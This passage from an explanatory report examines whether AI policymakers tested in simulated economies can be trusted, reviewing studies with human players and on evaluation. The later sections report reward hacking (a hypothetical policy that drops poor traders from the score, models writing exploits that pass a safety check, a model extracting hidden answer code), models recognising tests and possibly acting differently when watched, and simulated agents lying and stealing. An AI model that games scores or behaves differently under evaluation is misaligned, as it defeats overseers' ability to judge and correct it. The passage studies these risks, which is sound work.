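Each model appears once as policymaker and once as public in both the matched and the mixed pairs, so subtracting the mixed average from the matched average cancels out general differences in skill. If, for example, the matched pairs scored 90 and 88 and the mixed pairs scored 80 and 82, the advantage would be 8 points, none of which would carry over to a human public. A small advantage would be less conclusive, because models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may share their mistakes.

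### Reacting to policies that no rule covers

Defenders of language model populations reasonably reply that other simulated populations often can't react to a new policy at all. EconGym's households, for example, can't respond to a higher retirement age by saving less. A modeler who wants this reaction has to write it in by hand, and that guess then determines the result. With a language model, one sentence in the prompt is enough to get this reaction. The same holds for a tax credit for repairing old appliances, and for a benefit with a confusing application form or a rule that people consider unfair, where hand-written equations have no natural way to represent the confusion or resentment.

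There is also some evidence that the reactions are right. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Luke Hewitt and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones. For unpublished experiments, which the model could not have read about, the correlation was 0.90. These correlations are much more relevant than the twins' correlation of 0.2, because choosing a policy requires knowing its effect on a group, which a model can predict correctly even if it is wrong about most individuals.

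Recitation can't easily explain the result on unpublished experiments. But these experiments mostly show people a text and then ask what they think or would do, which is close to what a language model already does. Working an extra shift, moving to another town or finding a cleverer accountant is less like responding to a text, and the simulated people in Regmi's town give some cause for concern. They kept sending invitations to talk although about 97 per cent of them failed, usually with a message that explained why. Simulated people who don't change their behaviour after thousands of clear error messages may also fail to discover a tax loophole.

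So the dispute is about whether language models can predict how real policies change what people do with their time and money. A randomised trial could settle it for a particular kind of policy. Researchers would choose a trial whose results are not yet public, such as one that offers different versions of a wage subsidy to different groups. They would run simulated populations using several language models and fixed prompts, and publish the predicted effects before the trial's results come out. They would compare these predictions with those of a simple rule based on earlier trials, for instance that doubling a subsidy doubles its effect.

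One correct prediction would prove little, since any method is sometimes right by chance. With 20 versions of a policy, chance alone would produce a correlation stronger than 0.44, positive or negative, only about one time in twenty. The defenders would have a strong case if the language models beat the plain rule mainly on the unusual versions, which the rule can't express. If the models did no better on those versions, their ability to react to anything would be of no use to a policymaker.

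Such a trial would still miss effects on wages and prices, because a subsidy for a few hundred people is too small to change them. To measure these effects, development economists have given money to most households in some villages and none in others, then compared local sales, wages and prices. Using a simulation to predict the results of a new trial of this kind, before anyone knows them, would test for the failure seen in the simulated Pokhara, where tourists' money reached businesses but went no further.

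## Tests of AI-designed policies on human players

Researchers can check a simulated public by replacing it with real people. An AI policymaker first finds a policy using simulated players, and then volunteers play the same or a similar game for money under that policy. This directly tests transfer, meaning whether a policy that scores well in a simulator also does well with people. The tests so far are small, with groups of 4 to 16 players and sessions that mostly last about half an hour.

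### Tax years of thirty seconds

Zheng and colleagues tested policies designed by the 2020 version of the AI Economist on human players. They recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short online tasks for pay, and had them play in groups of four in the grid world of Gather-Trade-Build. Each game lasted five minutes and was divided into ten tax years of 30 seconds. Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility.

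People are slower than simulated players, so the researchers simplified the game. They removed trading because every trading screen they tried was too hard to use. Moving and gathering no longer took any effort, and building a house took 50 per cent more. The screen also showed players how many more houses they could profitably build that year, so they did less of the optimising themselves.

Players still produced much less than the simulated people had. The researchers therefore divided all the tax brackets' income thresholds by three, so that about the same share of people fell into each bracket as in the simulation. For example, a bracket from 39 to 160 coins became 13 to about 53 coins.

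The games compared no tax, the US federal tax, the Saez tax and a fixed schedule taken from the AI Economist, nicknamed the Camelback for its shape. A first batch of 58 people played 57 games, and a second batch of 57 people played 68 games. In the first batch, the Camelback did about as well as the Saez and US taxes, and significantly better than no tax, on equality times output. In the second, it did significantly better than all three on a welfare score that gives more weight to people with fewer coins.

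This is encouraging, but it doesn't confirm the 16 per cent lead over the Saez tax that the 2020 paper reports in simulation. Zheng and colleagues describe the Camelback as only competitive with the Saez tax in simulation, so a draw on equality times output is roughly what the simulations predicted. The human game was also poorly suited to showing a lead, because players couldn't trade, and the Saez formula probably falls short in the full simulation partly because it ignores trade.

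Some choices in the analysis may have made the results look better. The paper reports each of the two scores for only one batch. The researchers also dropped 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins, which they took as a sign of lost connections or idle players. But output is part of the score, so if a tax made people give up, this rule would have removed the games that showed it. The researchers also chose the Camelback from several learned policies after finding that those with more random tax rates transferred less well.

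Output also varied widely between games, partly because some players blocked others' access to materials or trapped them in corners. Zheng and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to the lack of trade. A player who can't trade with the others has little reason to want them to prosper. This behaviour didn't appear in the simulation, which still ranked the taxes roughly correctly, perhaps because people blocked each other under every tax and the resulting error largely cancelled out in the comparison.

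### A redistribution rule put to the vote

In the AI Economist, researchers chose the welfare score. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues wanted the players to choose it, so in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022) they trained an AI system at DeepMind to find a rule that people would vote for.

Four people play ten rounds of an investment game. In each round, one "head" player receives 10 coins, and the three "tail" players each receive the same amount, between 2 and 10 coins. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players.

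The researchers compared three rules that correspond to well-known political positions. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. The liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contributed, so a poor player and a rich player who both give everything get the same amount.

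In a first experiment with 756 people, contributions fell over time under equal shares, because each coin a player contributed returned only 0.4 coins to that player. Contributions rose under the libertarian rule. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the poorer tail players soon contributed more, but the head player's contributions stayed flat.

The AI system then found its own rule in four steps:

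1. About 4,000 people had played pilot games under a variety of rules. The researchers used these records to train neural networks that predict how much a player will contribute next, given what all four have done so far. These networks became the simulated players.
2. The researchers added a model of voting. In the pilots, the best predictor of a vote was how much a player received relative to his or her endowment. If $q_A$ is the sum of these relative payouts over a game under rule A, a simulated player prefers A to B with probability

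$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-1.4\,(q_A-q_B)}}$$

A tail player with 4 coins a round who receives 4 coins more in total under A will therefore vote for A about 80 per cent of the time.

3. The AI system played millions of simulated games, adjusting its rule to win more votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. That rule had won a tournament among many possible rivals, with simulated players as the voters.
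4. New people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival, in varying order, and then voted on which to use in a final round of play for extra money. If three of the four chose a rule, the group had a 75 per cent chance of playing under it, so nobody could gain by voting against their real preference.

The researchers could then add the new games to the training data and repeat the process. These are the results for the final version of the rule:

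| Rival | Votes cast | Share for the AI's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on "rational" simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The paper reports 2,508 players in the first three contests, but the votes add up to 3,260, which fits the paper's total for all experiments better. The AI's narrow win over the liberal egalitarian rule came from games with equal or moderately unequal endowments. In the most unequal games, the AI's rule got 47.4 per cent of the vote, which is statistically a tie.

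### How the rule divides a pot

The rule the AI system found is close to the liberal egalitarian one, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins. Suppose the head player has 10 coins and puts in 6. The tail players have 4 coins each; two put in all 4 and the third puts in 1. The fund contains 15 coins, which grow to 24. The last column of the table shows a simplified version of the AI's rule, which pays nothing to players who contribute less than half their coins.

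| Player | Puts in | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | AI's rule, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 6 of 10 | 6.0 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 5.5 |
| Tail 1 | 4 of 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Tail 2 | 4 of 4 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
| Tail 3 | 1 of 4 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 0 |

With equal shares, the third tail player ends the round with 9 coins and would have had only 7.2 if she had put in all 4. Under the simplified AI rule, she ends with 3 and could have had 8 by putting in all 4. The real rule does not depend on earlier rounds, so a player who starts contributing in the next round immediately gets a full share again.

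The head player, who is the richest, puts in 6 coins and gets 5.5 back, so the rule makes that player subsidise the others slightly. This works only as long as the head player keeps contributing.

### Imitating people or optimising

The contest with the "rational" rule is the most relevant to simulators such as Gather-Trade-Build, because Koster and colleagues trained the AI system behind that rule on simulated players that maximised their own returns instead of imitating people.

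When endowments were unequal, this system learned to pay mostly the three tail players and neglect the head, a seemingly good way to win a majority. But the human head players soon stopped contributing, and everyone was worse off, including the tail players the rule favoured. When endowments were equal, the two AI rules behaved almost identically and people had no clear preference between them. By Parker's standard, the simulator with optimising players was adequate for equal endowments and inadequate for unequal ones, although the game was the same.

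Koster and colleagues conclude that human data may be crucial for this kind of work. That seems true of their game, but it is not always true. Apart from a later change to its tax brackets, the Camelback schedule came from a simulation without human data, and it still did reasonably well. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a study of the same investment game as Koster's, in which a rule trained on simulated players who adapted quickly to each new policy carried over to people.

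The AI's rule also beat rules made by people. The researchers trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund and paid them 2 pounds for every vote they won. These referees gave the tail players too little credit for generous contributions. They could take a player's past behaviour into account, which the AI system could not. But they had only that hour of practice in an unfamiliar game, so their defeat is weak evidence of how the system would compare with a finance ministry that has decades of experience with its own country.

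### Does winning the vote make a rule legitimate?

A critic could accept these results and still object that a majority vote in a game is weak evidence of legitimacy. People voted after about twenty minutes, mostly for the rule under which they had earned more. They didn't debate the rules beforehand, and nobody told them that an AI system had designed one. A government's tax is legitimate partly because citizens can argue about it, know who is responsible for it, and can remove that person.

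Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority at the expense of a minority, and suggest adding protections for minorities, like those in many countries' laws, to the AI system's goal. They consider the problem less serious in their game because poorer people outnumber richer ones, as in real societies. They say that their work does not support "AI government", and see the method as a way to develop policies, with elected people deciding whether to implement them. Whether players would have voted differently if they had known that an AI system designed the rule is a question they leave open. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the experiment, write that such votes offer "only a limited version of democracy", without deliberation, institutions or leaders who represent people.

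This reply is fair, but it means the votes are evidence only that people like living under a rule, which is worth knowing before a parliament debates it. We can't infer from the votes that people would accept an AI system's right to make the rule.

The point about minorities is less reassuring, because the neglected head player could hurt the "rational" rule only by withholding coins the others needed. A minority with little to contribute, such as people too ill to work, could not have punished the majority by withdrawing.

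### Sharing a resource that can run out

In the investment game, players get new coins every round whatever they do. *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) studies a harder problem, in which keeping more in one round leaves less for the next. A common pool starts with 200 units, its maximum. In each round, an allocation rule offers some of it to each of four players, who keep what they like and return the rest. Returned units grow by 40 per cent. If everyone returns about 71 per cent, the pool stays the same size, since $0.71 \times 1.4 \approx 1$. If the pool falls to zero, the game is effectively over.

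The simple rules in the study offer player $i$ the amount

$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}$$

where $R$ is the size of the pool and $c_i$ is what the player returned last time. With $w=1$ everyone gets the same, and with $w=0$ offers are proportional to past returns. The first experiment had 640 players in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each rule. With equal offers, people kept too much and the pool usually collapsed. With proportional offers, anyone who returned nothing once got nothing ever after. At least one player was still active at the end in 60 per cent of these games, but never all four.

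The AI system again trained on simulated players who imitated people, this time to maximise the total that players kept over 40 rounds. With real players, that total was about 150 per cent higher than under the proportional rule, the best of the simple rules. The Gini index was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4. All four players lasted to the end in about 36 per cent of games, only slightly more than the 30 per cent under an equal mixture of the two simple rules, although players kept much less under the mixture.

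The AI system offered more equal amounts when the pool was full and was stricter when it was low. When players returned too little, the system usually excluded them for one to five rounds, then made them a generous offer to bring them back.

The researchers tried to capture this in a formula people could understand. They kept the equation above but set $w=(R/200)^{22}$, which makes offers close to proportional unless the pool is nearly full. A player who returned nothing last time would be offered about 40 units with a pool of 198, about 4 with a pool of 180, and almost nothing with a pool of 100.

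Simulations of the players predicted that this formula would do about as well as the AI system, and it did in a second experiment with new people. Researchers can rarely check a prediction about an untried policy against its actual results. They could here because different groups can play under different rules at the same time.

A new version of the AI system, trained on more data, later produced a higher total than the formula but also more inequality. Players rated the formula fairer and easier to understand, and more of them wanted to play under it again. However, the researchers had explained how the formula worked but told players only the AI system's goal, so players may have preferred the formula partly because it had been explained to them.

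Koster and colleagues take this as a sign that AI can inform policymakers without replacing them. The result weakens the case for giving an AI system continuing authority, because a one-line rule that a legislature could read and amend provides most of the system's advantage. Gasztowtt and colleagues found something similar in Gather-Trade-Build, where the AI policymaker did equally well without its observations.

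AI systems have also helped groups cooperate without handing out money. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a system to recommend which members of a group should interact with each other. With 208 people in 13 groups, 77.7 per cent cooperated by the end, compared with 42.8 per cent in groups whose connections never changed. The system moved uncooperative people into small, highly cooperative neighbourhoods, whereas earlier methods had separated them from the rest. This leniency resembles the short exclusions in the common-pool game.

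### Why the policies carried over

In the DeepMind experiments, simulated and human players played the same game. A program calculated every payout exactly, so the simulator could be wrong only about what people chose to do. A simulator of a country can also be wrong about who trades with whom, how banks react and how much tax the government collects. The AI Economist's trial, which produced the least clear result, came closest to this situation because the researchers changed the game between simulation and test.

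The players who supplied the training data and those who tested the policy also came from the same kind of website, where people in Britain and the United States do paid tasks. Koster and colleagues collected no demographic data for the common-pool study and say they don't know whether its results hold for other populations.

Most importantly, the researchers could observe how people behaved under many different policies. The first training data for the common-pool game came from 537 games, 234 of them played under an early version of the AI system. The simulated players were therefore trained on the behaviour of people who had faced policies like the one the AI system later chose. Simulators fitted to national tax or interest-rate data lack this advantage.

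*HCMD-zero* (2022) takes this idea furthest, again using the investment game. Tacchetti and colleagues started with a random redistribution rule and had people play under two instances of it and vote. They trained simulated players on the results, used those players to find a better rule, and repeated the process with new people. After about seven cycles, the rule was more popular than strong alternatives designed by people.

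The researchers address the Lucas critique in practice by measuring behaviour again each time they change the policy. Repeating this cycle in a game takes another round of recruitment, whereas in a country it would take another tax reform.

The short games helped too, because a simulator's errors have less time to build up over 10 or 40 rounds than over a working life. Experience within a session doesn't seem to undo the benefits. In their fourth experiment, Koster and colleagues had groups play the common-pool game three times in a row. The total players kept rose from the first game to the third under the AI system and fell under the proportional rule. But three games are too few to show what people would do after years of looking for weaknesses in the policy.

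### What no player could do

The rational rule failed because one player in four resisted it in the only way available, by contributing less. Well-paid people in a real economy can also move abroad, take their income in another form, retire early, or pay someone to lobby for an exemption. None of the games allows this, so a simulated player trained on them could not have learned to emigrate, however closely it imitated people.

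The games also assigned roles at random, such as head player or skilled builder, and players couldn't study or switch jobs to improve their position, as people can over a career. If a tax discourages people from training as surgeons, the effect appears a decade later, which these games can't capture. Players had only a few dollars or pounds and half an hour at stake, so the results can't show how people respond when a policy affects their pension or the value of their home.

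Policies also took effect instantly and exactly as designed. A real tax has to pass a legislature, which may keep the popular parts of a proposal and drop the parts that fund them. In the investment game, the researchers tested only the complete rule, not a version a legislature might pass, such as one that kept the generous payments to tail players but removed the penalty for free riders.

People may also try to manipulate the AI system. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that a learned policy is not guaranteed to keep working when participants act strategically, and that people who know their behaviour will train the next policy may act differently to influence it. Players in these experiments had little reason to do so because they earned money only from their own session, but a business association that expects to pay tax for the next thirty years would have a strong reason.

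Koster and colleagues suggest trying the method next in places where data already exist and experiments are safe, such as auctions, queues at an amusement park, or incentives for contributors to an online community. An online community would be a useful intermediate step because its members stay for months or years, have reputations to protect, and can complain to the people in charge or leave.

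## Whether an AI policymaker behaves in a simulation as it would in office

The experiments with human players tested how people respond to a policy that an AI system designed, but they couldn't test how the system would behave with real power. Even a perfect simulator can't show this, because a simulation records only what the system did while researchers were scoring it. The system's score may have come from a flaw in the scoring, the system may act differently when it no longer treats the situation as a test, and the government may run a different model or prompt from the one the researchers tested.

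### Raising the score through a gap

Suppose a simulated town has ten people. Eight earn 30 coins a year and two street traders earn 5 each. The welfare score is equality multiplied by output, as in Gather-Trade-Build. To keep the code simple, the program deletes anyone who ends the year with no money. The AI policymaker tries two policies. One taxes the eight and gives each trader 5 more coins. The other bans street trading, which leaves the traders with nothing, so the program deletes them before it calculates the score.

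| Policy | Score in the simulator | Score with all ten people |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 205.6 | 205.6 |
| 5 more coins for each trader | 216.7 | 216.7 |
| Ban on street trading | 240.0 | 186.7 |

The ban scores highest in the simulator because only eight people with equal incomes remain. When the deleted traders are counted, it is the worst of the three policies. A system that learns by trial and error can find this policy without understanding what deletion means. A language model might find it sooner by reading the rules and working out what they reward. The optimizer's curse also overstates scores, but through luck, whereas leaving out the traders would inflate the ban's score in every run.

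AI researchers call this reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a score unhackable if raising it can never leave people with less of what they really want. They prove that hardly any score meets this standard when a system can choose freely among policies. Suppose the public values a point of equality twice as much as a point of output, but the score weights them equally. A policy that adds 3 points of output and removes 2 of equality raises the score by 1 and makes the public worse off by 1. Whenever the weights differ, a system with enough freedom can make some trade of this kind.

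Skalse and colleagues showed that if the system can choose only from a fixed list of policies, then under a mild condition some score that differs from the true goal is still safe to use. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) extends the theory from wrong scores to wrong simulators, with a similar impossibility result but no matching guarantee for a fixed list.

There seems to be no published case of an AI policymaker exploiting an economic simulator in this way. That is only mildly reassuring, because studies of AI policymakers usually report scores without checking how the system earned them.

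The closest case comes from Clean Up, the game in which apples stop growing unless somebody cleans the river. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026), language models write the programs that control the players. A safety check blocks any program that opens files or uses the network, but programs can still alter the running game. When the researchers asked for exploits, the models produced attacks that passed the check. Some removed the pollution or created apples directly, which benefited every player and so improved the measures of group performance. Anyone looking only at those measures would have seen excellent cooperation. The experiment doesn't show that models would look for exploits without being asked.

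*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes an experiment without such a request. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-30B, an open model from Alibaba, in a society simulated by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Trained only to raise its reward, the model rediscovered loopholes that real institutions had later closed. The loopholes were in institutions' rules rather than in a simulator's bookkeeping, so the result resembles the tax avoidance by high earners in Gather-Trade-Build. But it does show that a system can look for gaps without being told to if finding them raises its reward.

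A test of programming ability shows how much a record can depend on the way researchers score such behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, before a system fails half the time. In June 2026 it published three estimates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which differ only in how they count cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
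|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR considers none of the three figures robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in all three rows.

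Cheating would be harder to define for an AI policymaker than in METR's tasks, which come with rules. Economic simulators rarely list what a government may not do to raise welfare. One researcher might disqualify the ban on street trading as an exploit, while another might count it as a harsh but legitimate policy. If researchers decide which policies to disqualify after seeing the scores, they can make the system's record look almost as good or as bad as they like.

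### Recognising a test

METR also observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the test environment. If a system can tell that it is in a test, it could behave well there and differently in office. This concern applies to language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about how researchers test AI, but not to the original AI Economist, whose network received only data such as prices and incomes and had no concept of a test.

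*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 language models can tell tests from real use. It used 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, such as people's coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about whether it came from a test, and the transcript's score was the share of "test" answers. A model's accuracy was how often a randomly chosen test scored higher than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models achieved between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top, and within each company's family the newest model did best.

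An earlier benchmark by Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) found values of up to 0.83 overall and up to 0.95 for tasks in which the model acts over many steps, as a policymaker would. The two studies used different transcripts, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Both asked the models outright, which probably makes recognition look better than it would be unprompted. On the other hand, Li and colleagues had to assume the models answered honestly.

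A model at 0.89 could classify about 81 per cent of cases correctly if the scores follow two bell curves of equal width. If such a model misbehaved whenever it believed that a situation was real, it would mistake about 19 per cent of tests for real use, so its chance of behaving well throughout 20 independent tests would be less than 2 per cent. But 20 runs of one simulated economy are not independent. They share the same description, type of citizens and scoring, so a system that recognises one run as a test will probably recognise them all.

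Models sometimes mention, without being asked, that they are being tested. Li and colleagues cite the evaluation group Apollo Research, which found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in up to a third of runs testing for scheming, the covert pursuit of its own aims. They also cite Anthropic, the developer of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which reported that the rate for that model rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) adds that Claude 3.7 Sonnet often understood the purpose of such a test.

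An economy with a few hundred simulated citizens should be especially easy to recognise as a test. Several questions in *EvalDetectBench* help to show why, including whether a subtly wrong answer would harm anyone in the real world and whether somebody is using the output or only scoring it. The AI policymaker in the LLM Economist governs exactly 100 workers, receives its recent welfare scores, and is told to experiment first and settle on the best tax later. A real finance ministry has millions of taxpayers, statistics that arrive late and are revised after publication, and lobbyists who contact it before the budget.

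Researchers could try to disguise the test by taking a real conversation, deleting the last response and having the tested model write a new one, as Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025. A ministry could similarly give an AI system the real file on a past budget and ask for a decision. But this tests only a single decision, because nobody knows how the economy would have responded to a different budget. Li and colleagues also found that how much a transcript looked like a test still depended on which model wrote the original conversation, even after they had replaced the last nine messages.

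### Does recognition change behaviour?

Recognising a test need not change how a system behaves. A driver who always signals before turning also signals in a driving test, even though they know it is a test. On this view, a system that scores highly at recognising tests may never act on that ability.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, offer some support for this view. They studied six open models and found a signal in each one's internal activity that separates tests from real conversations. They then had each model answer 1,000 questions from an honesty test three times, and used another language model to judge whether the text showed any awareness of being tested. For each model, the judge found no such awareness in at least 93.9 per cent of responses and placed at most 0.2 per cent in the top category, in which a model adapts its behaviour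 strategically.

These low rates are weaker support than they seem. The judge could detect adaptation only if it was visible in the text, and Heidari and colleagues did not compare a model's honesty in tests with its honesty in real use. The internal signal also hardly predicted which responses would mention a test, so a model's failure to mention one is poor evidence that it hasn't recognised it. The models were fairly small, and a government would probably choose a more capable one.

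Li and colleagues cite several experiments that point the other way, in which directly altering the internal signal changed safety-related behaviour. At least some models' behaviour can therefore depend on whether they register a test. But artificially changing a network's activity can have side effects. When Heidari and colleagues did it too strongly, one model returned empty responses. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open problem whether models act on recognising a test when nobody intervenes or asks.

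Heidari and colleagues describe an outside organisation that declined to assess whether a leading model was misaligned, because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

Recognising a simulation could also make an AI policymaker's record look worse than it should. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave badly when it detects a simulation because nobody will suffer. It might try a 90 per cent tax on a hundred imaginary workers as an experiment but never propose it for real ones. Because the error could go in either direction, researchers can't correct for it by marking every score down.

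### Five towns with different fates

A simulation also records only how a particular model behaved under a particular prompt, in the runs the researchers happened to observe. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) at the company Emergence AI show how much can change when only the model changes. The company built a simulated town with more than 40 places, including a library and a police station, where ten AI characters live for up to 15 days. The characters need energy to survive and credits to pay for it. They can also propose laws, which pass with 70 per cent of the vote.

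No AI policymaker governs these characters, so this tests self-government rather than a tax authority. In each of four towns, a different model controlled all ten characters, and a fifth town used a mixture of the four models. The crime figures and survival times come from Emergence AI's *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a May 2026 blog post, and the rest come from the paper. The last column counts the proven cases in which a character begged for credits and falsely claimed to have none.

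| Model | Alive at the end | Crimes | False claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after about 4 days | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, within 7 days | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 | 7 |

For the mixed town, the paper's breakdown by character adds up to 237 crimes, not 352. The Gemini town had far more crimes than the Grok town because it lasted almost four times as long; both had about 46 a day. The Claude town had no crime but the most proven lies, so its rank depends on whether a reader cares more about crime or lying. Its characters also approved 98 per cent of the proposals they voted on, which is stable but isn't much evidence of careful debate.

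The prompt also contributed to these results. It describes theft as illegal and risky but also explains how to steal. It lists punching and intimidation among the ways to gain influence, then adds that violence is a crime. The "conflict mediator" is supposed to create real stakes, partly through physical confrontations. The models may therefore differ partly in how they handle contradictory instructions, and a clearer prompt might have produced a different ranking.

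### How many runs a claim needs

The company says it ran each set-up "several times" and found the same general pattern each time. It published figures from one representative run per town. It does not say exactly how many runs there were or how it chose the representative ones. Akkil and colleagues make no statistical claims about how the models rank, but news coverage treated the towns as a contest. Angelo's Fortune article, *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026), describes just one simulation for each of the five set-ups.

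One run is enough to show that something can happen, such as a town of Grok characters dying out in four days. A few runs can also establish very large differences. Suppose two models each run three towns, and all three of the first model's towns collapse while none of the second's do. If both models' towns were equally likely to collapse, and three of the six did, all three would be the first model's only one time in 20.

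A few runs can't show that something is rare, which is what a government would most want to know. Suppose a model's town stays free of crime in three runs. Even if 63 per cent of all such runs had crime, three clean ones in a row would occur about one time in 20. It would take 59 clean runs to show with 95 per cent confidence that crime occurs in fewer than 5 per cent of runs. The ten characters in each town add little evidence, because they react to one another and one early theft can affect everything that follows.

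*EcoGym* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2026), which is unrelated to EconGym, tested language models at running a vending business, freelancing and managing an online platform for up to a simulated year. Each model had five runs of the vending task and three of each of the others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned an average of 242 as a freelancer, but the spread between runs was 374, so the average is a poor guide to what it would earn in another run. The same model ranked first of nine at managing the platform and last at freelancing, so a good record in one simulated economy may not carry over even to another.

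### Other systems in the same economy

A model's behaviour may also depend on which other AI systems it deals with. In the Grok town, 4.6 per cent of the characters' actions broke the rules against violence, theft and arson, compared with 0.4 per cent of Grok characters' actions in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. This is plausible, but the evidence is a comparison of two published runs, and the mixed town had only three Grok characters.

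There is much less evidence for the reverse claim, that a safe model starts to misbehave when placed among models that do. Emergence AI's post says that Claude characters took up intimidation and theft in the mixed town. But the paper lists three violations by Claude characters in 8,168 actions, all by one character whose assigned role was to take risks that others avoid.

An AI policymaker would face the same uncertainty if taxpayers, banks and lobbyists used AI systems of their own. Researchers would have to test it against a range of these systems, including ones that try to mislead it, and repeat the tests whenever those systems or the policymaker's own model changed. Akkil and colleagues warn that others can reproduce their results exactly only while the AI companies keep the same versions available. A tax authority that rents its model from such a company could find in the middle of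 a budget year that the version that did well in testing is no longer available.

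## What medicine, engineering and government require before a simulation counts as evidence

A metal implant can heat up in an MRI scanner by absorbing energy from the machine's radio waves. Doctors can't safely measure the damage in patients, so manufacturers simulate the heating, check the simulation with laboratory tests, and submit the results to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Medicine, spaceflight and the British government have written standards for deciding when to rely on a computed result. None was designed for an AI policymaker, but their methods also work for a tax simulator.

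### Three kinds of check

Verification checks whether a program correctly implements its designers' equations and how large its numerical errors are. It needs no real-world data. Validation compares the program's results with real-world observations that weren't used to build it. Uncertainty quantification estimates how far off a result could be.

Suppose a simulator predicts that a tax will raise $5 billion. Verification would catch a programming error that counts some households twice. Validation would compare the simulator's predictions for earlier taxes with the revenue the government collected. Uncertainty quantification might replace the $5 billion with a range of $3 billion to $6 billion. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) divides this uncertainty into two kinds. One is variation in the system itself, such as in next year's demand for exports. The other is lack of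 knowledge, which research can reduce, such as not knowing how much high earners dislike work.

"Verify" and "validate" don't always mean the same thing. Oreskes and her colleagues used "verify" to mean proving that a model is true, which is far more than engineers mean by it. The British government's manual for analysts, the Government Analysis Function's *The AQuA Book* (2025), defines validation as ensuring that an analysis meets its users' needs. A minister who hears that analysts have validated a model should therefore ask whether they compared it with real events.

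### How the FDA decides what evidence is enough

In November 2023 the FDA issued its final guidance, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*. It extends V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). As *Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models* explains, the main rule of V&V 40 is that a model needs more credibility when relying on it is riskier.

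The FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan (2024) went through the method's nine steps in an FDA webinar on the guidance. A manufacturer first states the question, which has to be about the device rather than the model. "Is the device safe?" is too broad, but "Will the implant resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load?" is specific enough. Second, the manufacturer describes the context of use, meaning what the model will calculate and what other evidence will help answer the question.

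The third step is to assess model risk, which depends on the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision. Influence is low if animal tests also help to answer the question, and high if the simulation is the only source of evidence. The consequence for a patient can range from inconvenience to death, and the manufacturer should consider both the likelihood and the severity of harm.

In the next three steps, the manufacturer plans the evidence. For each kind of evidence, it defines levels of rigour and chooses one to suit the risk. For bench tests, the levels might be one sample, several samples, or enough samples for a statistical conclusion. The manufacturer then explains why the planned evidence would be enough, and the FDA recommends asking for its opinion at this point. Finally, the manufacturer carries out the plan, judges whether the results support the intended use, and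 writes a report.

Setting the standard in advance makes it harder to lower once the results are in. AI policy studies rarely have this protection. Even at the FDA, a manufacturer that misses one of its goals may still argue that the evidence is adequate.

The guidance lists eight kinds of evidence and doesn't always require validation. A manufacturer may instead support a model's realism by showing that it fits known data well or by arguing that its assumptions are plausible. The guidance doesn't specify how much evidence is enough for a particular device. Like Parker's idea of adequacy for purpose, the method requires people to state what they are relying on a model for, but experts still have to judge whether the model is good enough.

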